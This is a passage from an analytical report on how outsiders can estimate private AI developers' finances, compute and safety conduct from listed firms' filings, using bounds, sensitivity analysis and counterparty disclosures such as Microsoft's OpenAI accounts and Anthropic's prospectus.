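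Weights can reproduce the average for all five of 1.23 million H100-equivalents, for example by raising DeepMind's weight from 25% to 45% and splitting the rest equally among the other three. But an outsider who applied these weights to safety scores would mostly be substituting DeepMind's score for OpenAI's, just because both use a lot of compute.

Subset selection is even less suitable because it improves a sample by discarding firms, and only nine of the fifteen developers in the table near the start are publicly listed.

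### Splitting an industry's change into its parts

When an industry's average improves, economists often want to know whether individual firms improved or better firms grew. A decomposition splits the change into these parts. *Superstars or Super-Villains?* (2025), a study of Indonesian firms, sets out a common version that also separates the firms that enter and leave:

contribution of entrants = entrants' final share × (entrants' average − survivors' final average)

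contribution of exits = exiting firms' initial share × (survivors' initial average − exiting firms' average)

The rest of the change comes from the survivors, either because their own scores changed or because business shifted between them.

A decomposition based only on listed firms can miss the main cause of a change in the industry average. Suppose two listed developers have 30 units of compute each and score 40 and 60 for testing, while a private developer has 40 units and scores 80. Weighted by compute, the industry average is 62. If the private developer grows to 140 units and no one's testing changes, the average rises to 71, entirely because compute has shifted towards the developer with the highest score. The average for the listed firms stays at 50, and an outsider using only their data would see neither the rise in the industry average nor the shift in compute that caused it.

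It can also show changes that didn't happen in the industry. In the earlier example, a developer scoring 80 joined two listed developers scoring 40 each. The newcomer makes up a third of the listed group and scores 40 points more than the others, so entry contributes 13.3 points, the entire rise in the listed mean. This is correct for the listed group, but no developer entered the industry.

Cherniwchan and Najjar (2026), in *Sample Bias in Decompositions of Economic Dynamics*, show that the standard practice of applying decompositions to sample data gives biased estimates of each contribution. They also show that treating the contributions as unknown quantities and estimating them with standard statistical techniques can remove the bias for common sample designs. In their application to India, sample bias meaningfully changes the estimated contributions of firms' growth, entry and exit to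 productivity growth.

Weighting each firm by the inverse of its chance of selection is unlikely to work for listed AI developers. In a designed sample, a researcher usually knows that chance, so a firm with a one-in-ten chance can represent ten firms. But developers choose whether to list, and nobody knows how likely any of them was to do so.

Even with complete data, conclusions may depend on the choice of measure. *Decomposing Aggregate Productivity* used data on all US manufacturers from 1977 to 2012 and found that the results were extremely sensitive to how researchers measured each firm's productivity. Measures of how carefully a developer tests its models are much less settled than measures of productivity, so an outsider should expect results that are at least as sensitive.

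### Worst-case bounds

In 1989, the economist Charles Manski proposed that researchers with missing data start by assuming nothing about the missing values and report the whole range of answers that the data allow. Economists call this partial identification, because the data narrow down the answer without determining it exactly.

Suppose an outside group scores developers from 0 to 100. Listed developers average 60 and have a coverage share, w, of 0.8. The private developers' average must be somewhere between 0 and 100, so

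lowest industry mean = 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 0 = 48

highest industry mean = 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 100 = 68

The industry mean is therefore between 48 and 68, while the private mean can be anything from 0 to 100. The industry range is (1 − w) × 100 points wide, so higher coverage narrows it, but scoring the listed developers more precisely doesn't. If coverage is measured by compute at the end of 2025, counting xAI and Anthropic as listed cuts the width for the five large American developers from 58 points to 28, but leaves the range for OpenAI unchanged.

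Statisticians have long complained that such ranges are too wide. William Cochran helped develop a similar idea for surveys in the 1950s but, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), abandoned it because the results were often very conservative. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, replies that researchers with a wide range should accept weaker conclusions than they would like. His "Law of Decreasing Credibility" states that stronger assumptions make an inference less credible.

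Trends are harder to bound than levels. If coverage stays at 0.8 and the listed mean rises from 60 to 66, listed developers add 4.8 points to the industry mean. But the private mean could have fallen from 100 to 0 or risen from 0 to 100, so the change in the industry mean could be anywhere from −15.2 to +24.8. If the outsider can argue that the private mean moved by at most 10 points, the range shrinks to between +2.8 and +6.8, and the industry must have improved.

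The method also requires a minimum and a maximum possible value. A score has both, but spending has no obvious maximum. For compute, an outsider could set the maximum at the number of chips manufacturers have sold, minus those other companies are known to use.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) recommends adding assumptions step by step and reporting how each changes the range. Readers can then stop at the last assumption they believe. The steps for the example above might look like this.

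| What the outsider knows or assumes | Private mean | Industry mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0–100 | 48–68 |
| Private developers have earned 35 of the 100 points and missed 10 | 35–90 | 55–66 |
| The private mean is within 20 points of the listed mean | 40–80 | 56–64 |
| The private mean is at least as high as the listed mean | 60–100 | 60–68 |
| The private mean is no higher than the listed mean | 0–60 | 48–60 |
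| The private mean equals the listed mean | 60 | 60 |

The second row is the easiest to defend because it relies mostly on evidence. Private developers publish safety reports, which may let an outsider confirm that a developer ran certain tests and skipped others. If a report doesn't mention a test, the outsider should mark it as unknown instead of scoring it as zero. A report that nobody can check supports a narrower range only for readers who trust the developer.

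The 20-point limit needs some independent basis, such as the spread among listed developers. If the most and least careful of them are 25 points apart, a private developer 50 points below their average would be very unusual. It would still be possible, since OpenAI's estimated compute is already outside the listed developers' range.

Assuming a direction for the selection bias narrows the range a lot, but the right direction is hard to know because OpenAI's stated reasons for staying private could support either one.

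The last row gives a single answer because of the assumption that listing is unrelated to testing. Statisticians call a version of this assumption "missing at random". Manski argues that it is rarely credible for passively observed data, as opposed to data from a well-run experiment. An outsider who applies the average for listed companies to the whole industry makes this assumption, often without saying so.

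A wide range of possible scores can still support a decision. Manski recommends minimax regret, which means choosing the action whose worst shortfall from the best possible choice is smallest. Suppose an audit of a private developer costs 10 units and prevents a loss of 30 if the developer's true score is below 50. If the score could be anything, auditing wastes at most 10, while skipping the audit loses up to 20 more than auditing would have, so minimax regret favours the audit.

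### How different private developers would have to be

In sensitivity analysis, as Molinari describes it, the researcher instead begins with a model that gives a single answer, then relaxes its more doubtful assumptions to see how far the answer moves.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an identity that is useful for this. If p is the listed mean, a is the industry mean and every developer counts equally, then

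p − a = r × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of developers that are listed, and σ is the standard deviation of scores across all developers. The correlation between being listed and score, also across all developers, is r, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. The identity holds exactly, whatever firms' reasons for listing. In the earlier four-developer example, σ is 20 and half the developers are listed at first. The error is −20, so r is −1. After one private developer lists, r is −0.58 and the error is −6.7.

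In a large population, even a tiny r can make an estimate much less accurate. Meng used data from the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large survey of US voters, to estimate that r was about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump in 2016. With an r of that size, an estimate based on answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than one from a random sample of about 400.

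The AI industry has the opposite problem. If four of five developers are listed and σ is 20, an r of 0.005 causes an error of only 0.05 points. But in a group of five, r would typically be about 0.5 in magnitude even if listing were random, causing an error of 5 points. The listed mean can therefore mislead even if developers' reasons for listing have nothing to do with safety.

Researchers can't calculate r from a sample alone, as *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) points out, so an outsider can't calculate it from listed developers. Calculating it requires a measurement of the whole population, such as an election result. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) calculated r for a 2024 presidential election poll whose respondents were chosen to resemble the electorate. Before weighting, r averaged well above zero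 for Trump's support but close to zero for Kamala Harris's. Matching on visible traits had not removed the bias, and the same sample was much better for one question than for another. Similarly, listed developers could be a good guide to private developers' spending but a poor one to their testing.

With so few developers, it is easier to ask how low the private mean would have to be to overturn a conclusion. If someone concludes that the industry mean is at least T, the conclusion is wrong when the private mean is below

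(T − wp)/(1 − w)

The table gives this threshold for a listed mean of 60. The first two coverage shares are the compute shares for the five developers before and after the 2026 listings.

| Conclusion | Coverage 42% | Coverage 72% | Coverage 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industry mean is at least 50 | Wrong if private mean is below 43 | Below 24 | Below 10 |
| Industry mean is at least 55 | Wrong if private mean is below 51 | Below 42 | Below 35 |

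To overturn the first conclusion, private developers would have to score only 17 points below listed ones at 42% coverage, but 50 points below at 80%. A 50-point gap seems unlikely unless they hardly test at all. Higher coverage doesn't make conclusions about an individual private developer more reliable. If an outsider infers from the listed mean of 60 that OpenAI scores at least 50, a gap of just over 10 points makes that wrong at any level of coverage.

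A conclusion about a trend can be more fragile when coverage changes. Suppose the listed mean rises from 60 to 66 while coverage rises from 42% to 72%, and the private mean stays the same. The industry mean will have fallen if the private mean is above about 74, so private developers would need to be only moderately better than listed ones for the apparent improvement to be false.

### What each method needs

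The table compares these methods with the residual method and the Heckman correction.

| Method | What it needs | Where it fails | Do AI data supply it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residual method | A reliable industry total | Small errors grow as coverage rises | Roughly for compute; not for safety conduct |
| Heckman correction | Many firms and a good exclusion restriction | Too few listings to estimate | No |
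| Post-stratification | Each cell's share of the industry and a comparable listed firm in each cell | Cells with no listed firm, or with unusual ones | Not for OpenAI |
| Subset selection | A large pool of firms and official averages for each cell | Missing types of firm; totals that the largest firms dominate | No |
| Decomposition | Shares and scores for all firms, or a sample of known design | Mistakes a listing for entry and misses private growth | Rough compute shares; no scores from filings |
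| Worst-case bounds | Coverage, the listed mean, and lowest and highest possible values | Ranges often too wide to be useful | Yes for safety, once someone scores the listed developers |
| Sensitivity analysis | Coverage, the listed mean and a view on which gaps are plausible | People may disagree about what is plausible | Yes, except for evidence on the gap |

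## What listed investors and suppliers reveal about a private developer

Sensitivity analysis needs some evidence of how far private developers differ from listed ones, and other companies' filings contain a little. OpenAI publishes no accounts, but Microsoft owns part of it and rents computing capacity to it, and has to report on both. Microsoft's reporting is an example of counterparty disclosure, which is information about a private developer in the filings of a listed investor, supplier, landlord or customer.

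Microsoft's figures on OpenAI come from OpenAI's own transactions, so an outsider can use them without assuming that OpenAI resembles Alphabet or Anthropic. But Microsoft reports only its side of those transactions, and only in the detail its shareholders need.

### Calculating a loss from an investor's share of it

A company that has significant influence over another, but not control, normally uses the equity method of accounting. This usually means a stake of between 20% and 50%. The investor records what it paid, then adds its share of the other company's profits each quarter and subtracts its share of the losses. If the developer loses L and the investor's share is s, the investor books a loss of B = sL. An outsider who knows B and s can therefore calculate

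L = B/s

Microsoft's 10-Q for the quarter to September 2025 made this possible for OpenAI. The filing, as quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*, confirmed that Microsoft accounted for its OpenAI investment using the equity method. It also showed that Microsoft had paid $11.6 billion of the $13 billion it had committed to OpenAI.

Microsoft booked a loss of $4.1 billion on OpenAI that quarter. An analyst on the earnings call thought this was too large to be just Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses and asked whether the accounting had changed. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Lost $12 Billion in the Previous Quarter*, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, replied that the entire increase came from that share. Her answer matters because the formula fails if B includes anything else, such as a write-down of the investment.

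Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is less certain. Deep News' *Microsoft's Financial Report Suggests OpenAI May Have Incurred $12 Billion Loss* described a calculation by Firoz Valliji, an analyst at the brokerage Bernstein, that used a stake of 32.5%. Others used 27%, Microsoft's share after OpenAI reorganised its ownership at the end of October 2025.

Tax also changes the answer. Microsoft's results announcement gave the effect on its net income as $3,086 million. This is lower than $4.1 billion because a loss on OpenAI reduces Microsoft's own tax, by about 25% of the loss. If N is the after-tax figure and t is the tax rate, the formula becomes

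L = N/(s(1 − t))

An outsider who divides the after-tax figure by the stake and forgets the (1 − t) will understate OpenAI's loss by a quarter.

| Microsoft's assumed share of losses | Using $4.1 billion, before tax | Using $3.086 billion, after tax, uncorrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27% | $15.2 billion | $11.4 billion |
| 32.5% | $12.6 billion | $9.5 billion |
| 40% (illustrative) | $10.3 billion | $7.7 billion |

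The best single estimate is probably $12.6 billion. It uses the pre-tax loss and the larger stake, and Hood said the new ownership agreement had not affected the quarter. The widely repeated figure of $11.5 billion seems to combine the after-tax loss with the 27% stake. Using the after-tax loss makes that figure too low, but using the smaller stake partly offsets the error, so it is only about 9% below $12.6 billion. heise's *Microsoft quarterly report reveals double-digit billion loss at OpenAI* put the loss at up to $12.1 billion.

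Even the $12.6 billion estimate could be wrong by a few billion dollars. OpenAI was raising money in 2025, which may already have pushed Microsoft's share below 32.5%. OpenAI also capped investors' returns, so Microsoft's share of losses may not have equalled its share of ownership. Near 32.5%, changing the assumed share by one percentage point changes the estimate by nearly $0.4 billion.

The estimate of how fast OpenAI's loss grew is more robust than the estimate of its size. Microsoft's after-tax loss on OpenAI was $523 million in the same quarter of 2024, so it grew 5.9-fold in a year. If Microsoft's share of losses and its tax rate were the same in both quarters, OpenAI's loss also grew 5.9-fold, whatever that share was. If the share fell, OpenAI's loss grew faster.

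A net loss also differs from the amount a company spent, because it can include stock given to employees and changes in the value of securities the company has issued, neither of which uses cash. Epoch AI put OpenAI's cloud bill for all of 2025 at $16.3 billion. A loss of $12.6 billion in one quarter is more than 75% of that, so much of the loss probably came from things other than compute.

### After OpenAI's recapitalisation

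OpenAI's recapitalisation in October 2025 converted its for-profit business into a more conventional company and left Microsoft with a stake of about 27%. Microsoft still uses the equity method, according to a bubbles.town summary of its March 2026 10-Q, but the calculation no longer works.

A dilution gain can hide a developer's losses in an investor's accounts. Suppose a developer has net assets of $10 billion and an investor owns 30%, which it records at $3 billion. New investors then pay the developer $20 billion for a tenth of the company. The first investor's stake falls to 27%, but the developer's net assets rise to $30 billion, so the stake is now recorded at $8.1 billion. The investor books a gain of $5.1 billion even though the developer has earned nothing. If the developer lost $15 billion in the same quarter, the investor's share of the loss would be about $4 billion, and it would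 still report a gain of about $1 billion.

Microsoft's quarterly figures have this problem. The table applies the formula to them mechanically, using a 27% stake and a 25% tax rate.

| Quarter to | Effect of OpenAI on Microsoft | What the formula implies for OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | $7.6 billion gain, after tax | $37 billion profit |
| March 2026 | $19 million loss, before tax | $0.07 billion loss |
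| June 2026 | About $0.5 billion gain, after tax | $2.5 billion profit |
| September 2026 | $207 million gain, after tax | $1.0 billion profit |

OpenAI obviously did not make a profit of $37 billion in the last quarter of 2025. The later figures look more plausible but are no more reliable, because Microsoft reports one net figure for its OpenAI investments. OpenAI may have nearly broken even in the quarter to March 2026, or it may have lost several billion dollars while another dilution gain offset Microsoft's share of the loss. A loss seems more likely, since OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors that March.

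Adding up quarters hides still more, because a gain in one quarter can offset a large loss in another. Microsoft reported a net gain of $5.9 billion on OpenAI for the nine months to March 2026. That total includes the $4.1 billion loss from the first quarter, which implies a pre-tax gain of about $10 billion in the second.

An investor also normally stops booking its share of a developer's losses once they have reduced its recorded investment to zero, unless it has promised more money. After that, the developer's losses can grow without affecting the investor's accounts.

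### What OpenAI pays Microsoft

Microsoft's filings now reveal less about OpenAI's losses but more about its purchases. Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*, reported that Microsoft's 10-K for the year to June 2026 included $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI. In the next quarter alone, the figure was $10 billion, or about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, noted that this was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface devices.

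The $10 billion is a useful lower bound on OpenAI's costs in that quarter, because OpenAI also rents from other suppliers and pays its own staff. The figure includes the share of OpenAI's revenue that Microsoft receives under their agreement, so it doesn't measure compute alone. If that share came to $2 billion, for example, OpenAI would have bought $8 billion of services. Outsiders also can't work out what the services cost Microsoft to provide because, as Prior pointed out, Microsoft doesn't disclose its profit margin on them.

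The filings contain some information about how OpenAI pays. According to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), a German report that relies on TechCrunch for these details, the amount OpenAI owed Microsoft rose from $6.0 billion at the end of June to $7.2 billion at the end of September. That is about 66 days of revenue at the quarter's average rate. Microsoft generally asks for payment within 30 to 60 days, but OpenAI wasn't necessarily paying late, because Microsoft records a receivable when it recognises the revenue, which can be before it sends the invoice.

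US accounting rules require a company to report when one customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, though not necessarily who the customer is. A statement that there is no such customer also puts an upper limit on what any one customer spent. Microsoft said that no customer exceeded 10% in the quarter to March 2026, when its revenue was $82.9 billion, so OpenAI accounted for at most $8.3 billion. Customer concentration reveals more when the supplier is small, because less spending is needed to reach the threshold.

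Microsoft provided 62% of the cloud company CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, the year before CoreWeave listed. But Microsoft used some of the capacity it rented to serve its own customers, so the largest customer in CoreWeave's accounts was not necessarily the developer using the chips.

Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reported an analysis of filings that attributed about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI. If that is right, rapid growth in Microsoft's AI revenue is mostly evidence of OpenAI's spending, and only weak evidence of demand from anyone else.

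### SpaceX's contract with Anthropic

The most detailed disclosure about a private developer's compute in 2026 came from a supplier about to list. SpaceX's May 2026 prospectus revealed that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at the Colossus and Colossus II data centers. Huxiu's *马斯克要当“太空版黄仁勋”* (2026), a Chinese account of the prospectus, gave these terms and added that the monthly fee would be lower while the capacity was being brought into service.

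Three years at $1.25 billion a month comes to about $45 billion, but according to Huxiu, either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Anthropic was therefore committed to only three months' payments at any time, or $3.75 billion. The $45 billion figure is a fair guide to what the two companies expected in May 2026, but an outsider who treated it as a debt would have overstated Anthropic's obligations by more than $40 billion.

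An outsider also cannot tell from the price how much computing Anthropic was buying. To convert dollars into chips, they would have to assume a rental price, which depends on the type of chip, the length of the contract and who pays for electricity. Huxiu cited reports that Anthropic would use the capacity for inference, meaning running finished models for customers, but the payment would have been the same for training or safety tests.

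The contract was visible partly because SpaceX was relatively small. Payments of $3.75 billion a quarter were large compared with its total revenue of $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but would have been less than 5% of Microsoft's.

SpaceX's listing also revealed the terms of its deal with another private company, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which SpaceX later bought. SpaceX agreed to supply Cursor with chips and to work with it on improving models, including Grok. If SpaceX gave up its option to buy the company, it would owe $10 billion: a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion in deferred fees for services. Outsiders could learn from these terms that two developers planned to build models together, which is more direct evidence of a developer's conduct than a spending total. Such detail is rare, and it appeared here because the agreement was also a possible acquisition.

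### Contracted backlog

Suppliers also report backlog (formally, "remaining performance obligations"), which is revenue from signed contracts for services they have not yet provided. Backlog can reveal a developer's plans years before the spending appears in any company's reported income.

Oracle's backlog rose from $138 billion to $455 billion in the quarter to August 2025. Oracle did not name the customers behind the increase, but newspapers soon reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing over roughly five years. Outsiders needed both the filing and the news reports to link the increase to OpenAI, so their conclusion depended on the newspapers' sources as well as Oracle's accountants.

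Microsoft's commercial backlog was $677 billion in September 2026, 73% more than a year earlier. As part of the recapitalisation, OpenAI had committed to buying an additional $250 billion of services from Microsoft's Azure cloud. If OpenAI had used none of those services by September, they would make up 37% of the backlog. Anthropic had also committed $31 billion to Microsoft, according to the draft prospectus that Parekh described. The backlog therefore combines the commitments of two competing developers with those of many thousands of ordinary businesses.

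A supplier's backlog also combines near and distant commitments. In March 2026, Microsoft had a commercial backlog of $627 billion and expected to recognise about 25% of it as revenue within 12 months. The contracts had an average remaining length of about two and a half years. A developer can therefore add a large amount to its supplier's backlog without using any more chips that year, and if its plans change, it may later use far fewer than the backlog suggests.

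Microsoft acknowledges this last point in its accounting policies, where it says that estimating backlog can involve significant judgment and that it considers the possible renegotiation of commitments. Contracts also differ in how easily a customer can cancel. Anthropic's draft prospectus listed about $450 billion of cloud agreements, most of which the company could not cancel. Yet Parekh noted that Anthropic could exit a $45 billion deal with one supplier, Nscale, under certain conditions. The SpaceX contract had almost the same headline value and a simple 90-day exit. Accounting rules generally exclude from backlog any revenue that a customer can cancel without a substantial penalty, so backlog should measure firm commitments better than the totals in press releases do. But a developer that runs short of money may still be unable to buy what it has promised to buy.

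### Gains on an investor's stake

Investors that don't use the equity method often record a stake at fair value, which is an estimate of what a buyer would pay for it. For a private developer, the estimate usually depends on the share price in its latest funding round. If an investor owns 10% of a developer whose valuation rises from $100 billion to $300 billion, it books a gain of about $20 billion, ignoring dilution, even if the developer lost $10 billion in the meantime. Under the equity method, the investor would have reported a $1 billion share of that loss.

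The two methods gave opposite impressions of OpenAI in the quarter to September 2025. SoftBank, which carries its stake at fair value, reported a large gain because investors were valuing OpenAI more highly. Microsoft reported the $4.1 billion loss. Both could be right, because SoftBank's gain reflected the earnings investors expected from OpenAI in future, while Microsoft's loss reflected what OpenAI had just lost.

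In the same quarter, Amazon reported pre-tax gains of $9.5 billion from its investments in Anthropic. An outsider could infer that Anthropic's valuation had risen a lot, which its funding announcements had already made clear, but could infer nothing about its revenue, costs or compute. The gains were also a poor measure of how far the valuation had risen that quarter, because Amazon held some of its investment as convertible notes, and the accounting for such notes can delay part of a gain until they convert into shares.

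Alphabet's filings were less specific. In early 2025 it reported an unrealised gain of $8 billion on its stake in an unnamed private company, which press reports identified as Anthropic. For the quarter to March 2026, Microsoft reported unrealised gains of $1.6 billion on all the equity investments it still held, without a breakdown by company. Some of this may have come from its investment in Anthropic, but an outsider can't calculate how much.

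New investors in a funding round often receive rights that existing shareholders lack, such as getting their money back first if the company fails, so multiplying the price they pay by the total number of shares overstates what the company is worth. Now that Anthropic's shares trade on Nasdaq, its investors can use the market price instead.

### Missing, merged and late information

The most common reason an outsider can't trace a developer through a counterparty's accounts is that the accounts combine the developer's figures with others. Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2025 included its share of OpenAI's losses in a $4.7 billion expense called "other, net", without itemising it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's OpenAI losses hidden as part of $4.7 billion 'other' expense*. In March 2026 Microsoft gave the OpenAI part separately, including $2.7 billion of losses for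 the nine months to March 2025, but that information was by then a year old. Microsoft's main income statement is still of little use for tracing OpenAI, because its single line for other income, $10.7 billion in the year to June 2026, mixes OpenAI with interest, derivatives and every other investment.

Leases raise the same difficulty. By March 2026, Microsoft had signed $196.6 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centers. Some of those data centers will presumably serve OpenAI, but Microsoft doesn't match leases to customers in the notes to its accounts.

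Companies that must file a material contract can redact terms that are not material and that they treat as confidential. These are likely to include prices, delivery dates and the number of chips. An outsider may therefore be able to read the dispute-resolution clause but not how much computing power the contract covers.

Filings also arrive late and cover different periods. Microsoft reported its September 2026 quarter on October 28, so some of OpenAI's purchases were almost four months old when outsiders first saw the total. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, Oracle's in May and SoftBank's in March, so an outsider who adds up their annual figures for OpenAI combines three different 12-month periods. An equity-method investor may also book a developer's results up to three months late if it can't get the accounts in time.

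Selection bias also arises here because some developers have more listed counterparties than others. In Anthropic's draft prospectus, commitments to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom made up at least $412 billion of a total of about $610 billion, or roughly two thirds. Up to $86 billion, or 14%, was for Nscale and Lambda, which were private at the start of 2026. An outsider with access to every listed supplier's contracts would still have missed a substantial part of Anthropic's plans. Much less information about DeepSeek, which is funded by a private Chinese hedge fund, appears in any company's filings. A developer with few listed counterparties may still be large or spend heavily.

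This selection also varies over time. Outsiders learned about Anthropic's $1.25 billion-a-month compute contract six months before Anthropic listed, because SpaceX was preparing to list. A running total of private developers' compute contracts, compiled from public filings, would have jumped by about $45 billion in May 2026, regardless of when the contract was signed.

### Which conduct leaves a trace

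Listed investors and suppliers record what a private developer buys, what it owes and what its shares are worth, but they have little reason to record what it does with its models.

| A private developer's conduct | Trace in counterparties' filings | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Net losses | An equity-method investor's share | New funding can produce gains that hide the loss |
| Purchases of compute | A supplier's revenue from the developer | May include other payments; covers one supplier |
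| Plans to buy compute | Backlog and material contracts | Customers may cancel or renegotiate |
| Ability to raise money | Fair-value gains | Reflects investors' expectations, not spending |
| Division of compute between training, inference and safety tests | Almost none | The supplier charges the same for each |
| Testing before release | None | No payment large enough for a counterparty to report |
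| Security of model weights | Occasionally, if a breach is material to a supplier | Covers failures, not precautions |
| Decisions to delay or withhold a model | None | At most a fall in purchases, with many other explanations |

The size of the payments explains much of the difference. A $20 million contract from OpenAI for an outside laboratory to test a new model would be very large for such work, but it would equal only 0.2% of what Microsoft received from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026. The laboratory would probably be private or a charity and file nothing with the SEC, so no listed company's accounts would change if OpenAI cancelled the tests.

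## What the SpaceX and Anthropic prospectuses showed about earlier estimates

SpaceX and Anthropic published prospectuses in 2026, which let outsiders check what they had believed about the two frontier developers while both were private. Anthropic's is the better test because Anthropic is a single business and several estimates of its finances had appeared months earlier. The company published its S-1 on October 26 and added third-quarter results in an amendment a week later. Auditors have examined the annual figures but not the quarterly ones, though the company is legally liable for both.

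Augment, which provides data and brokerage services for private shares, made the fullest earlier attempt. On June 4, three days after Anthropic submitted its confidential draft S-1, Augment used announcements and press reports to piece together what the filing might contain. Also in June, Quartz (2026) gave a figure for Anthropic's 2025 revenue, and that summer the website inter.capital added up the company's known compute contracts. A negative error in the table means the estimate was too low.

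| Item | Estimate | Source | Basis | Anthropic's figure | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue, 2025 | $10 billion | Quartz, June | Not stated | $4.6 billion | +117% |
| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | $4.8 billion | Augment, June | Leak | $4.73 billion | +1.5% |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $10.9 billion | Augment, June | Leaked projection | $11.56 billion | −5.7% |
| Operating profit, second quarter of 2026 | $559 million | Augment, June | Leaked projection | $974 million | −43% |
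| Commitment to Amazon | Over $100 billion | Augment, June | Company statement | $110 billion | −9% |
| Commitment to SpaceX | Up to $45 billion | inter.capital, summer | SpaceX's filing | Up to $84.5 billion (September draft) | −47% |
| Chip leases | About $36 billion | Augment, June | Press reports | About $161 billion | −78% |
| All compute commitments | $145 billion | inter.capital, summer | Filing and company statements | About $800 billion | −82% |

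### Revenue, profit and losses

Augment's estimate of Anthropic's revenue for the first quarter of 2026, $4.8 billion, was very close. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gave revenue of $16,286 million for the first half and $11,555 million for the second quarter, which leaves $4,731 million for the first. But Augment's estimate came from figures that Anthropic had shown its investors and The Wall Street Journal had reported. The comparison mostly confirms that the newspaper reported the number correctly and that Anthropic had told investors roughly what it later told the SEC. It doesn't test whether an outsider could have estimated revenue without such a leak.

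Investors had seen a projection for the second quarter, so the error includes ordinary forecasting error as well. The projected revenue and profit imply operating expenses of $10.34 billion, only 2% below the actual $10.58 billion. Projected revenue was 6% too low, but projected profit was 43% too low, because profit is a small difference between two large numbers. Leaks about the third quarter were also closer on revenue than on profitability. Mowshowitz cited revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the amended prospectus gave $16.96 billion and 15%.

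Quartz's figure for 2025 was more than double the true one, probably because Quartz confused revenue with run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's quarterly figures imply revenue of about $2.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025, or $8.2 billion at an annual rate. Revenue was growing so fast that the run rate at the end of December could well have been near $10 billion.

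Run rates can also understate revenue. Anthropic announced a run rate of $14 billion in February 2026. That is $3.5 billion a quarter, 26% below its actual revenue that quarter. The $47 billion run rate it announced in May is $11.75 billion a quarter, within 2% of the second-quarter figure.

Augment gave no estimate of compute costs, which it listed among the questions that only the filing could answer. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that compute and infrastructure took 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $9 billion, down from roughly twice revenue a year earlier. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts capital expenditure at only $482 million. An outsider who judged Anthropic's use of compute by its capital expenditure would have missed about 95% of the cost.

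The biggest surprise was Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, compared with an operating loss of only $693 million. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, attributed $72.4 billion of the net loss to an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and the recorded value of what it owed the noteholders rose with its valuation.

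The equity-method calculation that outsiders have applied to Microsoft's accounts estimates a developer's net loss, which can be far larger than its operating loss. If a listed investor had owned 10% of Anthropic and booked about $8.1 billion as its share of the net loss, dividing by 10% would have correctly given a net loss of about $81 billion. That was more than 100 times Anthropic's operating loss.

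Augment also reported an objection from the writer Ed Zitron, who argued that the projected profit reflected favourable accounting for compute and not a lasting margin. Anthropic did return to an operating loss in the third quarter, of $567 million. It attributed the loss partly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice and high prices, which supports Zitron's doubts about how long the profit would last. But it also blamed a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, without which it would have made an operating profit of $1.4 billion.

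### How $518 billion of commitments became $895 billion

Outsiders' estimates of commitments were much less accurate. inter.capital's $145 billion figure covered three agreements, with Amazon, with SpaceX, and with Google and the chip designer Broadcom. But the Amazon agreement's $100 billion and the SpaceX agreement's $45 billion account for the whole figure, so it seems to have included no amount for the Google and Broadcom agreement, whose size was public in gigawatts but not in dollars. In the prospectus, Anthropic's commitments to Google and Broadcom came to about $276 billion.

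SpaceX's filing gave an exact figure, $45 billion, but it covered only one contract. Anthropic's draft referred to several agreements with SpaceX, some of which the companies may have signed later. The $45 billion was only about 6% of the October total. Augment's $36 billion figure for chip leases was the debt that investors were raising for one purchase of chips, not the rent Anthropic would pay on all its chip leases.

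Even with the prospectus in hand, it was hard to say how much Anthropic had committed. In September, Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, listed six partners from the leaked draft:

- Broadcom, $161.2 billion in equipment leases
- Google, at least $111.1 billion
- Amazon, $110 billion
- xAI, up to $84.5 billion
- Microsoft, $31.4 billion
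- the chipmaker AMD, more than $20 billion

These add up to $518 billion, but that total combines the minimum Anthropic owed Google with the maximum it could owe xAI, most of which it could cancel with 90 days' notice.

Anthropic left the total blank in its October S-1, so readers calculated their own. Forlini gave a figure of up to $567 billion, and Tully added up seven contracts to get $630 billion. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, gave $750 billion, while Parekh and Mowshowitz both gave roughly $800 billion. All five were describing the same contracts in the same document, so the spread of more than $230 billion comes from differences in what they chose to count.

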